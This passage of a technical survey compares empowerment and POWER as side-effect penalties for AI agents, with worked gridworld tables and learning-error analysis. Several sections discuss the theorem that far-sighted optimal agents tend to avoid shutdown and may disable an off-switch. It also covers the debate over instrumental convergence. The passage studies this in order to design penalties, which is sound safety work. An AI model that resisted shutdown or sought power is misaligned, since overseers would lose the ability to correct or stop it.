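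In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the state. H(S | A) is therefore 0, and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S). Entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each state and giving these sequences equal probability. The entropy of k equally likely states is log₂ k, so n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. One possible state gives 0 bits, eight give 3, and each doubling adds 1.

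Researchers first had agents maximize empowerment, because this keeps an agent's options open. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing empowerment instead, so that an agent would avoid positions from which it could easily cause side effects.

But the number of bits depends on how designers describe the agent's actions. According to *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2017), a blog summary of the paper of the same name, the ability to press a button is one bit of empowerment, however large its effect. The button might ring a doorbell or open a dam. Empowerment can also overstate an agent's influence. If a camera records everything a robot does, each action sequence leaves a different recording. With five possible actions, the robot's n-step empowerment is then 2.32n bits, even if it changes nothing except the recording.

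A small change to the list of actions also matters. On an open grid, a robot that can move in four directions or stand still could be on any of 61 squares after five steps. Without the option of standing still, it could be on only 36, because five moves can't take it to a square an even number of moves away. The robot is hardly any weaker, but the measure drops from 5.93 bits to 5.17.

Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing only reductions in empowerment and concluded that this would miss some side effects. For example, a robot could destroy a vase and put a lamp in its place. If the lamp can stand in as many places as the vase could, the number of reachable states stays the same. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions minimizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment.

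### One maze at three horizons

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv tested empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze, and Salge and colleagues report the results. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The state is the agent's position, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach within n steps.

For comparison, the table also includes two simpler places: a closed room of three by three squares with the agent in the middle, and an endless field without walls.

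| Horizon | Closed room | Maze | Open field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | at most 2.32 bits | 5 squares, 2.32 bits |
| 5 steps | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 11 to 46 squares, 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 61 squares, 5.93 bits |
| 100 steps | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 100 squares, 6.64 bits | 20,201 squares, 14.3 bits |

With a horizon of one step, only the walls right next to the agent matter, so a prisoner in the middle of a cell has as much empowerment as someone in an open field. With a horizon of five steps, the prisoner has less. In the maze, five-step empowerment is low in dead ends and high at squares close to many corridors.

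With a horizon of a hundred steps, the agent can get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square has the same empowerment and the map is flat. This happens as soon as the horizon is as long as the longest route between two squares. Salge and colleagues call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent finds nothing in the world that distinguishes one place from another. (Measures based on average attainable value also flatten, as γ approaches 1.)

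A flat map gives an empowerment-seeking agent no reason to prefer one direction over another, but it suits a penalty because the agent can move around without incurring one. Only permanent changes register. If the agent walls off a quarter of the maze and stays outside it, its empowerment falls from 6.64 to 6.23 bits. At this horizon the measure behaves much like undiscounted relative reachability and also ignores a head start. Unlike relative reachability, it lets a gain of 25 states cancel a loss of 25.

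### The one horizon at which the machine appears

The factory robot is an example of what can happen at horizons between the short ones and those where the map is flat. Suppose the robot can make any of 8 products in a single step without the machine and any of 80 with it, and the state records only its latest product. Its empowerment is 3 bits without the machine and 6.32 bits with it, a gain of 3.32 bits. Delivery again takes fifty steps. One step after ordering, the robot is 49 steps from having the machine and can use it on the 50th step from then. If it idles for that first step instead, it can order on the next step and use the machine on the 51st.

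| Empowerment horizon | Penalty for ordering, one-step comparison | Penalty after a fifty-step wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 steps | 0 | 3.32 bits |
| 50 steps | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 51 steps or more | 0 | 0 |

With a one-step comparison, the penalty detects the order only at a horizon of 50 steps, where it captures the entire gain. At 49 steps neither future includes the machine, and at 51 both do. This is an extreme case of Turner's objection that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". With a 50-step wait, the penalty detects the order at every horizon up to 50 steps, but not at longer ones. As with attainable utility, a short value horizon after a long wait works best, though the difference is much sharper for empowerment.

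The result also depends on what the state records. If the state includes the delivery date as well, a robot that hasn't ordered can bring about more distinguishable futures than one that has, because it can still choose whether and when to order. With a five-step horizon, ordering *lowers* the robot's empowerment by 2.58 bits. A penalty on gains alone would count the order as a loss of power.

### A box outside the horizon

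Klyubin and colleagues showed how much the agent's sensors matter by putting a box in the middle of an open grid and mapping five-step empowerment with the box either pushable or fixed, and either visible to the agent or not. When the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. When the agent can push the box but not see it, the map is flat, as if there were no box. When the box is fixed, empowerment is lower nearby because the box is in the way, whether or not the agent can see it.

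Empowerment is normally calculated from what the agent itself perceives, so any influence it has beyond its sensors counts as zero. This is worrying for a safety measure, so a penalty would have to use the designers' own description of the world instead.

In all four versions, a box more than five steps away does not affect the measure. A robot six steps from an unlocked control panel has the same five-step empowerment as a robot in an empty hall. Moving one step closer may incur a penalty, but a distance of six steps provides little protection.

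Even with a short horizon, empowerment often reflects the structure of the whole world. In the maze, squares with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other squares, most of which lay outside the agent's horizon. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) found a similar relationship in a world with a pushable box and in randomly generated networks. The relationship seems to hold because most small worlds are alike throughout, so a well-connected neighborhood is usually near the center. It fails when the box is out of range, and more generally when some part of the world follows different rules. Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had worked out which kinds of world it holds in.

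*The Geometry of Empowerment* (by Ji, Myers, Levine and Eysenbach) has since proved a connection between empowerment and a different kind of centrality. In the theorem, each way of behaving is a point, given by the mixture of future states it leads to, and the distance between two points is how easily an observer could tell their mixtures apart. Empowerment is the radius of the set of all mixtures the agent can bring about, and a state with a large radius is central in that sense. In a test grid, an agent seeking such states first picked up a key that opened extra rooms and then went to the middle of the enlarged area, so the measure does reflect the value of a tool. But the theorem doesn't show that empowerment over a short horizon can detect distant structure, because the mixtures depend on the horizon.

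### When a second step reverses the ranking

When outcomes are uncertain, empowerment is no longer a simple count, and the horizon can change which of two states ranks higher. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a world with three states and two actions. The two actions have overlapping outcomes in state 1, where one of them leaves the agent in place nine times out of ten and otherwise takes it to state 2. In state 2, each action has its own distinct outcome. The agent can never leave state 3.

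They report the results as an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 raised to the empowerment in bits.

| Horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2, all sequences equally likely | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

At one step, state 2 gives the agent more control than state 1. The order reverses at two steps because the agent can then reach all three states from state 1, though not reliably. An agent that moves from state 2 to state 1 therefore loses 0.23 bits on a one-step measure but gains 0.12 bits on a two-step measure. By five steps the gain shrinks to 0.01 bits. A penalty on gains would not apply to this move at one step, would discourage it at two, and would barely discourage it at five.

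The last row shows why the definition takes a maximum. If the agent chose at random among its 32 five-step sequences, most of them would end in state 3, and the agent would appear to have almost no power in state 2. The maximum gives weight to the few sequences that keep the outcomes distinct. A penalty needs the maximum too, because an agent trying to gain power will not choose its actions at random.

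### The price of long action sequences

With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which makes 3,125 for five steps, almost ten million for ten, and about 10⁷⁰ for a hundred. In a small deterministic maze, a program can avoid listing them by spreading outward from the starting square and marking each square it reaches. This shortcut fails with noise, because the maximum depends on the spread of outcomes for every sequence. Jung and colleagues report that the standard algorithm's time and memory grow with the square of the number of sequences, so with five actions, going from three steps to five would multiply both by 625. Their experiments typically used three or five steps.

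One of three ways to make longer horizons feasible to compute is pruning. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv calculate empowerment over a few steps, keep only the action sequences that contribute most to it, and start again from the states where those sequences end. If several sequences lead to the same state, they keep only one. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it favors actions that make a difference early. Ordering a machine changes nothing the robot can sense for fifty steps, so the first round of pruning may well discard that action.

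Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, try random action sequences instead and count the different states they lead to. This works only in deterministic worlds, where reaching a state once proves that the agent can reach it again. If ten states are reachable and random sequences end in each equally often, fifty tries will find almost all of them. If 91% of sequences end in the same state and 1% in each of the others, their formula predicts that fifty tries will find between four and five states, and the empowerment estimate is 2.2 bits instead of 3.3.

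The shortfall is worst for states that take a long, exact plan to reach. Suppose building the machine at home takes fifty steps, each requiring one particular action out of five. A random sequence of fifty actions then succeeds about once in 10³⁵ tries.

The variational method trains a neural network to guess an agent's action from the states before and after it. The better the guesses, the more information the action must have carried. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, use this to calculate a lower bound on empowerment that approaches the true value as the guesses improve. For n-step empowerment, the network guesses the whole sequence of actions from the first and last states. Their agents then plan a path through states with high empowerment. The designers can change the length of that path without estimating empowerment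 again, so the planning horizon is separate from the value horizon here too.

Sampling and the variational method both underestimate empowerment. This is harmless for a robot that seeks empowerment, which is the use these researchers had in mind, but it would make a penalty too small for power that the estimator had trouble finding. When the penalty is the difference between two such estimates, it can be too large or too small, which is hardly better.

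### Adding up all the horizons

A designer can avoid choosing a single n by using many. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define discounted empowerment as a weighted sum:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

E₁, E₂ and so on are the empowerment values over one step, two steps and so on, up to the length of the episode, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They introduced the sum because 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere in their grid, which gave an agent little to aim for.

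The experiments tested whether agents that first practiced seeking empowerment would then learn faster to reach particular squares in the grid. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, practice with any horizon helped, though horizons that were too short or too long helped less. The discounted sum did well without any tuning of the horizon. The benefit was smaller with more advanced algorithms, and one of them, PPO, showed no clear improvement. The experiments in the noisy version of the grid used a fixed horizon of five steps.

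Schneider and colleagues report that performance, measured by how quickly agents learned to find their way around a grid, was sensitive to n but largely insensitive to λ, so they set λ to 0.95 throughout. In a penalty, λ matters a great deal because it also determines whether late power counts. These are the penalties, in bits, for ordering the fifty-step machine in a long episode.

| λ | One-step comparison | After a fifty-step wait |
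|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 61 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 131 |

The sum is an improvement because it removes the jump at fifty steps, but the one-step comparison now has the same weakness as in AUP. At λ = 0.95 it counts only 0.4% of the whole gain. If the machine took 500 steps to arrive, the penalty would be practically zero at λ = 0.95 and 0.02 at λ = 0.99. Choosing λ therefore still means choosing a horizon, and calculating the sum requires a value for every horizon up to the end of the episode.

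### Two ways to set the window, and what feedback adds

*The Geometry of Empowerment* uses a horizon of random length. The process ends after each step with probability 1−γ, and empowerment measures the agent's control over the state in which it ends. The paper restates the old result that, with a fixed horizon in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. With a random horizon, distant states count for less. At γ = 0.95, a plan that needs fifty steps to reach the machine has an 8% chance of getting that far.

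The paper compares two values of γ in grids divided into two rooms by a wall with a door. In one of the grids, empowerment is highest at the centers of the two rooms when γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps. When γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of twenty steps, it is highest at the door, from which the agent can quickly reach either room.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, keep a fixed window of T steps but measure empowerment over the whole path through it, not just the last state. They study how much power a person keeps while a robot acts alongside, so they treat empowerment as something to protect. They express it in bits per window, and in a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths.

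Counting the paths an agent can take, rather than the squares it can reach, preserves differences between positions at longer horizons. In a corridor of three squares, an agent can be on any square after two steps, wherever it started, so the ordinary measure no longer distinguishes the middle from the ends. But about 1.4 times as many paths start in the middle as at either end, and this ratio hardly changes as the horizon grows, so the middle keeps an advantage of about half a bit.

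The drawback is that a long window gives much more weight to trivial choices a person can repeat than to a single choice that matters, because the trivial choices add up without limit. In one of their examples, a robot can either let a person reach any of four goals or let the person flip switches unrelated to any goal. Over T steps, m switches give T·log₂(m + 1) bits, and N goals give log₂(NT + 1). With seven switches, four goals and three steps, this is 9 bits against 3.7, so a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would offer the switches. Under the same formulas, even a single light switch beats four goals from the fifth step on. At four steps the goals are still slightly ahead, by 4.09 bits to 4, but at a hundred steps the switch gives 100 bits and the goals 8.6.

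In both papers, the agent can also react to what happens during the window. The older definition is *open-loop*: the agent fixes all n actions in advance. This doesn't change where the agent can end up in a deterministic world, because it can foresee everything, but it can matter a lot when chance is involved. Suppose a panel has two buttons, one for each of two doors, and somebody rewires them at random before each use. A light then shows which button opens which door. An agent that must choose its button before seeing the light has 0 bits of control over which door opens, while an agent that can wait for the light has 1 bit.

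Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that feedback can never lower measured empowerment, because an agent that can react can also ignore what it sees and follow a fixed sequence of actions. An open-loop penalty can therefore understate the power of an agent that reacts, and the gap is likely to widen over longer windows, where more can happen by chance. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios while adding a lot of computation. The difference may be small in grid worlds with little noise, but a robot among people has to react all the time.

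Empowerment ignores what the states are worth, whichever way the window is set. *The Geometry of Empowerment* compares two states. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes. From the second, it can aim at any of three, but less reliably. The first state has more empowerment, but if rewards are drawn at random without favoring any outcome, the agent can expect more reward from the second.

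## Average attainable value for short-sighted and far-sighted agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al.) defines POWER as attainable utility averaged over many possible reward functions. Unlike empowerment, POWER accounts for the value of outcomes, but it doesn't assume a single goal. Its only horizon parameter is the discount factor γ, and changing γ can reverse which of two positions has more POWER.

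### What the formula averages

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s under the reward function R. To calculate the average, a designer has to decide how likely each reward function is. A simple choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent then acts optimally for each reward function.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for starting in s, whatever it does. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the measure would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

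When each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down scores 0.5, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in.

| Position | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can stay in this room or move to another and stay there | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Can stay in this room or visit another that sends it straight back | 0.665 | 0.611 | 0.584 |
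| Must spend one step getting to the position in the second row | 0.502 | 0.583 | 0.665 |

In the second row the agent gets the better of two rooms, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. In the third row the agent can also be in the better room on the next step, but if that is the other room, it can be there only every second step. Undiscounted reachability gives the two positions the same score because the agent can reach both rooms from either. The ranking of the last two rows reverses at γ ≈ 0.62, so which of them gives the agent more power depends on the horizon. But POWER changes continuously with γ, without the sudden jumps of n-step empowerment.

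The choice of reward functions matters too. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function considered rewards being shut down, then shutdown has the highest POWER. One commenter on later experiments with the measure objected that a superhuman machine that is good at making paperclips and useless for everything else would score low, although most people would call it powerful. This is a fair objection to POWER as a definition and a more serious one to a penalty, because a specialized agent could gain a lot of influence while its average attainable value over all goals hardly changed.

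### One maze, two horizons

Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI calculated POWER for agents on small grids. In 2022 they released their code, POWERplay, which anyone can use to redraw their figures. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and each square's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

On a three-by-three grid, the center has the most POWER. From there the agent needs at most two steps to reach any square, while from a corner it may need four.

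The next experiment used a maze with γ set to 0.01, so almost nothing beyond the next step counts. POWER was roughly equal across all the junctions, across all the corridor squares, and across all the dead ends. This is because, as γ approaches 0, POWER becomes the average of the best reward among the squares the agent can occupy on the next step. With k such squares, this average is k/(k+1), and at γ = 0.01 the true value is within 0.01 of that.

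| Place | Squares available on the next step | POWER at γ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.80 |
| Four-way junction | 5 | 0.83 |

Two junctions in the maze have the same four options. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner, while from the other it can reach any square in at most seven. At γ = 0.01, the two junctions have about the same average attainable value. At γ = 0.99, the high values are concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze, and junctions further out no longer rank among the highest.

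The same thing happened on an irregular grid of 220 squares. At γ = 0.1 the high scores were scattered over many local junctions, and at γ = 0.99 they were concentrated in a few places central to the whole grid. An animation of the maze shows the scores moving toward the center as γ gradually increases from 0.01 to 0.99.

### Why the map sharpens while the differences shrink

Turner and colleagues prove that far-sighted agents have less to gain from a good position than short-sighted agents do, at least among places that an agent can move back and forth between. These maps could easily be misread as showing the opposite.

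Suppose that every reward lies between b and c, and that the agent can get from state x to state y in one step. One thing it can do from x is go to y and then act as well as possible, so

V(x) ≥ R(x) + γV(y)

Subtracting both sides from V(y) gives

V(y) − V(x) ≤ (1−γ)V(y) − R(x) ≤ c − b

The last step holds because V(y) can't exceed c/(1−γ), the value of collecting the highest reward forever. If the agent can also get from y to x in one step, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two attainable utilities differ by at most c − b at any horizon.

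POWER leaves out the starting reward and rescales the rest, so the bound takes one more step. Write P(x) for the POWER of x under a single reward function. Going to y first guarantees the agent an average of (1−γ)R(y) + γP(y), and therefore

P(y) − P(x) ≤ (1−γ)(P(y) − R(y)) ≤ (1−γ)(c − b)

This holds for every reward function, so it also holds for the average. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two neighboring squares of a maze can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and by at most 0.004 at γ = 0.996. For squares k steps apart, the limit is (1−γᵏ)(c − b), which is 0.096 for ten steps at γ = 0.99.

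On the three-by-three grid, average attainable value is about 0.08 higher at the center than at the corner when γ is close to 0, but less than 0.02 higher when γ = 0.99.

In the maze animation, the color of a square shows its score relative to the highest and lowest scores in the same frame. The maps therefore show which squares score higher, but not by how much. For a corridor of three squares, the scores can be calculated exactly. The agent can reach every square from the middle in one step, so the middle scores 0.75 at any horizon, the average of the largest of three draws.

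| γ | Middle | Either end | Difference | Largest difference the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.052 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

All four rows would give the same map, with a bright middle and dark ends, if each were colored on its own scale. On one fixed scale, the last row would look as flat as the hundred-step empowerment map.

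The end squares catch up because a far-sighted agent loses little value by walking a few steps to a better square. Every square in these grids gains POWER as γ rises, since the agent can stay in a good square once it reaches one. POWER does not rise with γ in every environment, and the room that the agent can visit for only one step is a counterexample.

Gladstone AI tentatively suggested that several far-sighted agents might compete for the few squares where POWER concentrates. They would have little reason to do so in an otherwise empty maze, because the best square is only slightly better than its neighbors. The argument is stronger when one agent can shut another out, because the bound no longer applies once a move can't be undone. In the group's later experiments with two agents, agents whose goals didn't conflict still tended to compete over useful positions.

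### What a penalty on POWER would register

A designer could penalize an agent for the difference between its POWER after an action and its POWER after a no-op. At a long horizon, reversible moves would incur almost no penalty, which is what most designers want when a robot crosses a room.

The proof limits gains in POWER more tightly than losses. To show that y has little more POWER than x, it requires only that the agent can get from x to y in one step, which is true of any agent that has just done so. So in a deterministic environment, a single action can raise POWER by at most (1−γ)(c − b), even if the action is irreversible. A single action can lower POWER by far more, because the agent may have no way back.

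Turner and colleagues prove that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, moving to a new state never raises POWER, and lowers it exactly when the agent loses access to some cycle, a pattern of states it could have repeated forever. A penalty that counted only gains in POWER would therefore never penalize such an agent, whatever it acquired.

The factory robot from the earlier example illustrates the cases between the extremes. Its single reward function gives a reward of 0.1 per step without the machine and 1 with it. The table compares a robot that could have the machine in fifty steps with one that already has it and with one that can no longer get it.

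| γ | Having the machine, over being able to get it | Being able to get it, over never getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.350 | 0.550 |
| 0.996 | 0.160 | 0.740 |
| 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.857 |

Each row adds up to 0.9, the whole value of the machine, and the horizon affects only how that value is divided. In the short-sighted measure, nearly all of it depends on having the machine *now*, a lead that an idle robot could make up in fifty steps. In the far-sighted measure, nearly all of it depends on whether the robot can ever have the machine. If a supervisor cares about both, the designer would need two penalties with different value horizons.

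A POWER penalty is also weaker than AUP in that it averages over goals before measuring the change, so a gain for one goal can cancel a loss for another. AUP adds up the absolute changes for the auxiliary functions. Suppose a robot must choose between two wings of a building, each with ten rooms, and the door locks behind it. With uniform rewards, both wings have a POWER of 0.91, so a POWER penalty for choosing one over the other is zero. But for a typical goal, the best rooms in the two wings differ by about 0.09 in reward per step, and AUP counts that difference.

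### Far-sighted agents and shutdown

Turner and colleagues developed POWER mainly to prove a result about what agents will want. Its horizon is the agent's planning horizon, not the penalty's.

The result is easiest to follow for independent, identically distributed rewards. An agent that cares only about its average reward per step in the long run (γ = 1) will go to the terminal state (a state it can never leave) with the highest reward, however long or complicated the route. If it can reach eleven terminal states, each is equally likely to be the best one. If one of them is shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for ten in eleven reward functions. With a hundred terminal states, the share is 99%.

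The general theorem drops the assumption of independent rewards. It takes any distribution over reward functions and considers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. At least as many of the shuffled versions favor ending up in the larger set of terminal states as favor the smaller one. This requires several conditions:

- The world must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
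- The agent must follow an optimal policy for its reward function.
- It must maximize average reward, so it doesn't discount.
- The larger set must contain a relabeled copy of the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues have a related result for agents that discount, but its condition is stricter. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, matching them step for step, so any delay can break the match.

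A completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0) shows no such tendency. It picks the next state with the highest reward, and when rewards are identically distributed, every next state is equally likely to be picked. As an example with γ between 0 and 1, suppose an agent can either enter shutdown or walk down a corridor to ten rooms, in any one of which it can stay forever. With uniform rewards, the share of reward functions for which shutdown is the best choice is 1/2 − (9/22)γᵈ, where d is the number of steps in the corridor.

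| γ | One-step corridor | Fifty-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 13.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 25.2% |
| Approaching 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

An agent with γ = 0.9 avoids shutdown when the rooms it could reach are nearby, but is almost indifferent to shutdown when they are fifty steps away. Shortening the agent's planning horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues do, therefore weakens its incentive to avoid shutdown, provided the benefits of staying on arrive late.

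A far-sighted penalty may not stop a far-sighted agent from disabling its off-switch. With ten rooms ahead of it, an agent that stays on has a POWER of up to 0.91, compared with 0.5 after shutdown, so most reward functions give it a reason to disable the switch. But if the agent could still disable the switch one step later, a one-step comparison would hardly penalize disabling it now, as in the Correction environment.

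Researchers dispute how far the theorem applies to real systems. In his 2022 thesis, Turner extends it beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can redirect toward different goals, and shows that the tendency to seek power grows as more power is at stake. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems still fall well short of supporting fears of catastrophe. An agent need not pursue power by every available means just because power would help it reach most of its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

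Trained agents don't get their goals by random draw, which is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The objection matters less for a penalty, which only has to measure what an agent *could* do, not predict what it will want.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the theorems assume too much about goals, in particular that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of per-step rewards. In his own model, an agent has preferences only over final outcomes, so there is no discount factor. He finds some truth in the idea that most goals favor power, but proves that no notion of power that most goals would favor can rank every pair of options. This affects penalties because POWER does rank every pair, once the designer has fixed γ and a distribution of reward functions. Some of those rankings must then come from the designer's choices, as with the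 two positions that swap ranks at γ ≈ 0.62. Tarsney expects the idea that most goals favor power to predict behavior better when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

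## What long horizons cost when values must be learned

The calculations so far have used exact values, which a program can find on a small grid by storing a number for every state and action and correcting each one until it is right. Most real environments have too many states for that, so designers train a neural network to estimate attainable utility. The network's errors tend to grow with the horizon, and AUP is unusually sensitive to them because its penalty is the difference between two estimates.

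### Estimates built on other estimates

An agent could learn the value of a state by waiting to see how much reward it eventually collects, but this takes long episodes and gives very noisy answers. Many methods use *temporal-difference learning* instead, which trains the network after every step toward a target:

target = reward on this step + γ × estimated value of the next state

The target contains the network's own estimate of the next state, and the network learned that estimate from its estimate of the state after that. An error anywhere along the chain passes back to the beginning. If e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are the amounts by which the network misses its target at successive steps, the error in the first value is

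ε₀ = e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …

If the network makes the same error δ at every step, the errors add up to δ/(1−γ). Independent random errors that average zero partly cancel, so their total is typically only 1/√(1−γ²) times the size of a single error.

| γ | Constant misses multiplied by | Random misses multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 11 |
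| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 71 |

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives this sum for the undiscounted case. Training minimizes single-step errors, so a small training loss does not guarantee accurate values.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a chain of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step targets with 64-step targets, which add up the recorded rewards of 64 steps before using an estimate. The two networks missed their targets by similar amounts, but the one-step network's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. When Xu and colleagues lengthened a similar chain from 512 to 4,096 states, the value error under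 one-step targets rose by three orders of magnitude. Target errors of a constant size would have raised it at most eightfold, so the target errors must have grown too.

Long horizons also make learning less stable. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that the variance of the updates grows sharply as γ nears 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested four standard algorithms on simulated robots, and overall they did much worse at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes the same trade-off between covering the horizon and learning stably. Lowering γ does not solve the problem when the task is long and rewards are rare, according to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026). An auxiliary reward that depends on a machine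 fifty steps away is one example of such a task.

Multi-step targets shorten the chain, but they rely on the recorded actions being good. If each recorded action falls short of the best available one by 0.01 on average, then by Xu and colleagues' formula, 64-step targets put a value 1,000 steps from the end about 10 too low. Random one-step errors of 0.01 would put it off by only about 0.3. This matters for AUP because the recorded experience often comes from an agent that was pursuing something else. Most of that agent's actions are poor for the auxiliary function, so the network would underestimate attainable utility.

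Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives. On eight simulated robot tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, with γ = 0.9999, their method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step targets, though with only one random seed. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) penalizes estimates that break inequalities which correct values must satisfy. This also reduces the compounding, but introduces some bias when outcomes are random.

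Agents can learn over thousands of steps, at least in simulation. But an agent succeeds at a task if the best action gets the highest value estimate, whereas a penalty is accurate only if the size of the gap between two estimates is right.

### A small difference between large numbers

At γ = 0.99, when the factory robot orders its machine, AUP subtracts a value of 63.9 from one of 64.5, and the raw penalty is 0.54. A 1% error in either value is larger than the penalty. The next table compares the penalty with the error that a constant per-step error of 0.01 could produce. The last column gives the per-step error at which the resulting error would equal the penalty.

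| γ | Raw penalty for ordering | Value error from a miss of 0.01 | Miss that could hide the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0046 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.0047 |
| 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.0066 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.0054 |
| 0.996 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 0.0029 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.0009 |

The penalty is easiest to detect near γ = 0.98, where the effective horizon of 50 steps matches the time the power takes to arrive. For power that takes d steps to arrive, the best value is γ = d/(d+1). Even at the best value, the network must be accurate to within about 0.7% of the reward range on every step in the worst case. The requirement is looser when both estimates share the same errors, which cancel in the subtraction, or when the errors are random, because those build up more slowly.

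Learning errors obscure permanent losses much less. Kicking the credit card under the fridge lowers attainable value by almost 1/(1−γ), which grows with the horizon as fast as the error does. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step amounts to only about 1% of that loss. A learned penalty can therefore still reflect a broken vase at a long horizon, but the already small penalty for gaining power that is available tomorrow as well as today may be indistinguishable from the errors.

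*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tests much the same difficulty by adding 100 to every reward. This doesn't change which behavior is best, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every value, so the algorithms had to find small differences among very large numbers. Almost every combination of algorithm and task failed catastrophically. AUP has a milder version of this problem whenever its auxiliary rewards are all positive, because much of each value is then the same whatever the agent does.

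A longer waiting period makes the difference larger. After fifty idle steps, the raw penalty for ordering is 35.5 at γ = 0.99, far above the error of 1 in the table. But the agent needs a model of the world to simulate those steps, and if it has learned the model, each prediction starts from the errors of the last one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, shows that if each step adds a model error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after H steps grows roughly like εLᴴ/(L−1). With L = 1.1, adding up the errors gives about 14ε after the nine steps of the 2019 grid worlds and about 1,160ε after fifty.

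The error can grow more slowly than that. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the bound on the error in total reward rises with the square of the horizon. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reduces compounding error by using 100 models instead of the usual handful and by normalizing signals inside each network. This is practical in a simulator, but nobody seems to have tried it for an impact penalty.

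### SafeLife: a penalty with one learned value

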